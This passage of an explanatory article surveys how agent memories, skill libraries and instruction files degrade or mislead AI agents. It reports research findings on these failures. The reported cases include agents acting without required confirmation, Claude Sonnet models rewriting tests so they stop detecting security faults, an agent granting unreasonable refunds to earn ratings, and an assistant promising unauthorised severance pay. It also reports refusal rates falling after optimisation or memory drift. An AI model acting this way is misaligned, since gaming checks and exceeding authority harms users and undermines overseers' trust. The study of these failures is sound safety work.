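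The researchers tested this on 720 simulated requests. The table shows how often the agent published an object that should have failed because of something it depended on.

| Memory | Failing objects published | Checks per request |
|---|---|---|
| None; the agent checks everything | 0% | 4.05 |
| Separate facts | 61.9% | 1.08 |
| Mem0 | 42.2% | 2.01 |
| Separate facts, with every verdict withdrawn after any failure | 0.3% | about 3.35 |
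| Tether | 0.3% | 2.54 |

Tether needed 37% fewer checks than an agent that checks everything, and was almost as safe. Code followed the links more reliably than the model did. When the researchers gave the agent the linked records to read itself, it published 2.6% of the failing objects.

These results depend on the links being complete. In the main test, users stated each dependency in the same message that asked for the check. The agent published 9.4% of the failing objects when users stated the dependency in a session before the one with the request, and 22.1% when they stated it in a later session. Nearly all of these errors involved a missing link. With a weaker model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the agent published 30% of the failing objects even in the main test, because the model often didn't record a link or a failure.

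The lamp shop could have the same problem. If the agent had read the warehouse note and written "refund for this order: on hold", deleting the note would leave the hold in place. If the hold were linked to the note, a program could find and withdraw both.

### Decisions that need another look

Correcting an entry does not change the decisions an agent has already made with it. In their survey of agents with lasting memory, Ding and colleagues propose linking every action to the records that justified it. If a record turns out to be wrong, the developer then needs to revisit only the decisions linked to it. A shop that discovered a faulty import of delivery dates could look up the refusals that relied on those dates, without reopening every case.

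The logs show which records the agent received but not which ones it used, so the list will include some decisions that the bad record didn't affect. The developer can rerun the listed cases with the corrected record to see which results change. The list may also omit some affected decisions, because the agent may have copied the wrong date into a summary and worked from the summary. Ding and colleagues point out that deletion often removes one copy of a fact but leaves the summaries made from it. Some systems only lower the rank of old entries, so some queries can still retrieve them.

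Of the 435 works in the survey, only 27 offer any way to undo the effects of a bad record. The 27 include works that restore a stored fact, clean up after a half-finished task, or reverse something that has already happened outside the system, such as a payment. The last is the rarest and is sometimes impossible, since the shop can't unsend an email, for example.

### Keeping a library in order

Large libraries also collect duplicates, outdated instructions and skills that no longer fit together. Song, Pu and Zhao (2026), in *SkillOps*, call this "skill technical debt", after the software term for shortcuts that cause trouble later. Their program describes each skill by its preconditions, operation, output, validator (a check on the output) and known failures. It then gives the library a health score:

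H = average over all skills of [U + (1 − R) + C + (1 − F) + (1 − G)] / 5

U is the share of recent tasks that used the skill successfully, R measures duplication, and C is the share of the skill's connections to other skills where output and input match. F is the skill's failure rate, and G is 1 if the skill has no validator. The program can merge duplicates, repair or retire skills, add validators, and add adapters that convert one skill's output into another's input.

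A skill for product recalls might score low on U because recalls are rare, but the shop would badly need it during one. SkillOps protects such skills by retiring a little-used skill only if the library contains a duplicate. However, it finds duplicates with simple rules, so it can miss two skills that give the same advice in different words.

An agent with the full system succeeded on 79.5% of simulated household tasks, compared with 70.6% for the best rival. Much of this success came from a planner that chooses and connects skills during a task. The agent's success rate fell to 71.9% without maintenance and to 15.7% without the planner.

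In the fairest test of maintenance, seven other agents received the cleaned library and nothing else changed. Their success rates rose by 0 to 2.9 percentage points. The largest gain, from 38.2% to 41.1%, is about 16 more successes in 555 attempts, which could be chance. The paper also reports that SkillOps led rival agents by 31 points with 2,000 skills, most of them artificially damaged copies. But the rivals no longer received the correct details for each action, such as which object to pick up, while SkillOps apparently still did.

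People who maintain such text by hand mostly add to it. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,303 instruction files for coding agents, including AGENTS.md files. Depending on the tool, developers had changed 59–67% of the files more than once, typically one to three days after the previous change. In a sample of 100 later changes, 66 added instructions, 32 revised existing ones, and at most 19 deleted any. The median change removed fewer than 15 words. Old instructions can pile up this way, though the study didn't measure how many were out of date.

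Developers change the instruction files days apart, but this timing doesn't show why they change them. A developer may correct an instruction minutes after an error that occurs two days after the last change, so the timing doesn't support the researchers' argument that developers revise the files as projects develop, not to debug the agent. Only 14.8% of the files in a sample the researchers examined more closely covered security, so in most projects a person who traced an insecure code change to the instruction file would find no security rule to correct.

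The files may also be hard to read. A standard readability formula rated a typical file "difficult" or "fairly difficult", but its ratings agreed only weakly with one reader's ratings of 100 files.

### Can a reader predict what the agent will do?

Researchers don't seem to have tested directly whether people who read an agent's rules or skills can predict its actions. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) examines how people interpret system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give to models, but leaves to future work whether the models behave as those people expect. The practitioners in the AutoSpec study found its rules easy to understand, but nobody asked them to predict what an agent would do.

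Studies of other kinds of readable text suggest caution. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without and then with an explanation from the model. The explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance.

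In *Neural Transparency* (2025), 80 people wrote a system prompt for an emotional-support chatbot and predicted how strongly it would show traits such as empathy and sycophancy. Their predictions were consistently wrong for some traits, but the researchers judged them against scores calculated from the model's internal activity, not against the chatbot's actual conversations. In tests on artificial prompts, those scores were a good measure of empathy but a poor measure of the tendency to make things up, so some of the apparent errors may come from the scores. The model was also very small, with three billion parameters.

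### Narrow notes with wide effects

Agents often apply a note far beyond the situation in which they wrote it. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had agents do minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user told it not to keep asking. The agent wrote itself a note, and the researchers put that note into a new session with much higher stakes.

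On 200 tasks where the agent should have asked first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went ahead without asking about 80% of the time with a note and less than 1% without one. Claude Fable 5 did so about 5% of the time with a note and about 1% without one. The effect was just as strong in everyday tasks as in coding, although every note came from a coding chore.

Many of the notes were plainly too broad. One recorded that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". A reviewer could have caught that. But when a judge model rated how much each note permitted, the ratings were a poor guide to the danger. Agents acted unsafely 79.1% of the time with notes in the lower part of the scale and 86.0% with the broadest. (Only Sonnet 4.6 had rates that high, so these figures probably describe that model.)

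Whether a note stated a standing rule seems to have mattered more. When the memory file already held a long description of the user's hobbies, fewer of Sonnet's new notes stated such a rule, and Sonnet's rate of unsafe actions fell from 80.1% to 52.8%. The notes that did state a rule were as harmful as before.

Some notes were correct in their original setting but caused errors in another. Liang and colleagues had agents repair outdated software tests, and the agents often recorded advice such as "when a test disagrees, update the test". The researchers then gave them programs with real security faults and correct tests. In 82.3% of runs, Claude Sonnet 5 with its notes from ten repair sessions changed the tests so that they no longer detected the fault, compared with 3.2% without memory and 0.8% with full transcripts of the same sessions. The transcripts may have done less harm than the notes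 because they showed why changing the old tests had been right, though they misled Sonnet 4.6 in 44.7% of runs. A person who knew where the advice came from could see that it should apply only to outdated tests.

Automatic optimisation can have similarly unexpected effects. Shao and colleagues used a program to improve how an agent combined several model calls when writing code. The resulting process looked harmless, with the model making three attempts and a final step selecting an answer. But the agent's refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, because the final step tended to select more detailed answers, including harmful ones.

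A reader could have predicted a low refusal rate with simple arithmetic. If each of the three attempts independently refused 36.3% of the time, and the final step always preferred an answer to a refusal, the agent would refuse only when all three attempts did, or 0.363³ = 4.8% of the time. Attempts at the same request are probably not independent, so this can't be the whole explanation. Telling the final step to consider safety raised refusals only to 13.1%.

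### Drift without an attacker

An agent can also start to behave worse as it adds entries from ordinary work. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent collect strategies over three rounds of software repairs. Its refusal rate for requests for harmful code fell from 99.4% before the repairs to 54.4% with the strategies in its context. They didn't compare the strategies with irrelevant text of the same length, so the extra text may explain part of the drop. Telling the agent to treat its memories as reference material raised the rate to 66.9%. Deleting the strategies would restore the original rate, since the weights hadn't changed, but the agent would lose whatever it had learned about repairs.

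Another of their agents handled customer service for 100 rounds. It behaved stably until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. The researchers found in the logs that it had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. They concluded that it had learned to link refunds with good ratings. If they are right, a developer could repair the agent by deleting one record. They didn't report trying this, and they measured safety with only ten questions at a time.

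In other cases, no single record is bad. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that had summarised two emails about severance pay, one offering £15,000 and the other £25,000. It stored the range, and when a third employee asked what to expect, it promised £20,000. Both emails were genuine and the range was accurate, but nobody had authorised the promise. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, also describes experiences that are harmful only in combination. A reviewer who checks entries one at a time can miss these.

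Measuring this drift requires a control, because an agent's tasks can also change over time. When Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran an assistant on emails from Enron, an energy company close to collapse, violations accumulated even when it had no memory, as the emails became more sensitive. So they put the same questions to agents with increasing amounts of stored history, and counted only violations that didn't occur without memory. These became more common as the history grew. Changing the order of the history made little difference, so the accumulated content seems to matter more than its order.

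Outsiders can also plant harmful entries. Records of where each entry came from help a developer find and remove everything from the same source, but they aren't enough to identify which sources are malicious.

A monitor can also examine the retrieved entries before the model answers and remove the risky ones. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built one that caught 97.0% and 98.4% of violations in two tests, but these figures don't count false alarms. *MemAudit*, which searches for harmful entries after something has gone wrong, may also delete useful memories by mistake. A developer can undo such a deletion if the store keeps old versions.
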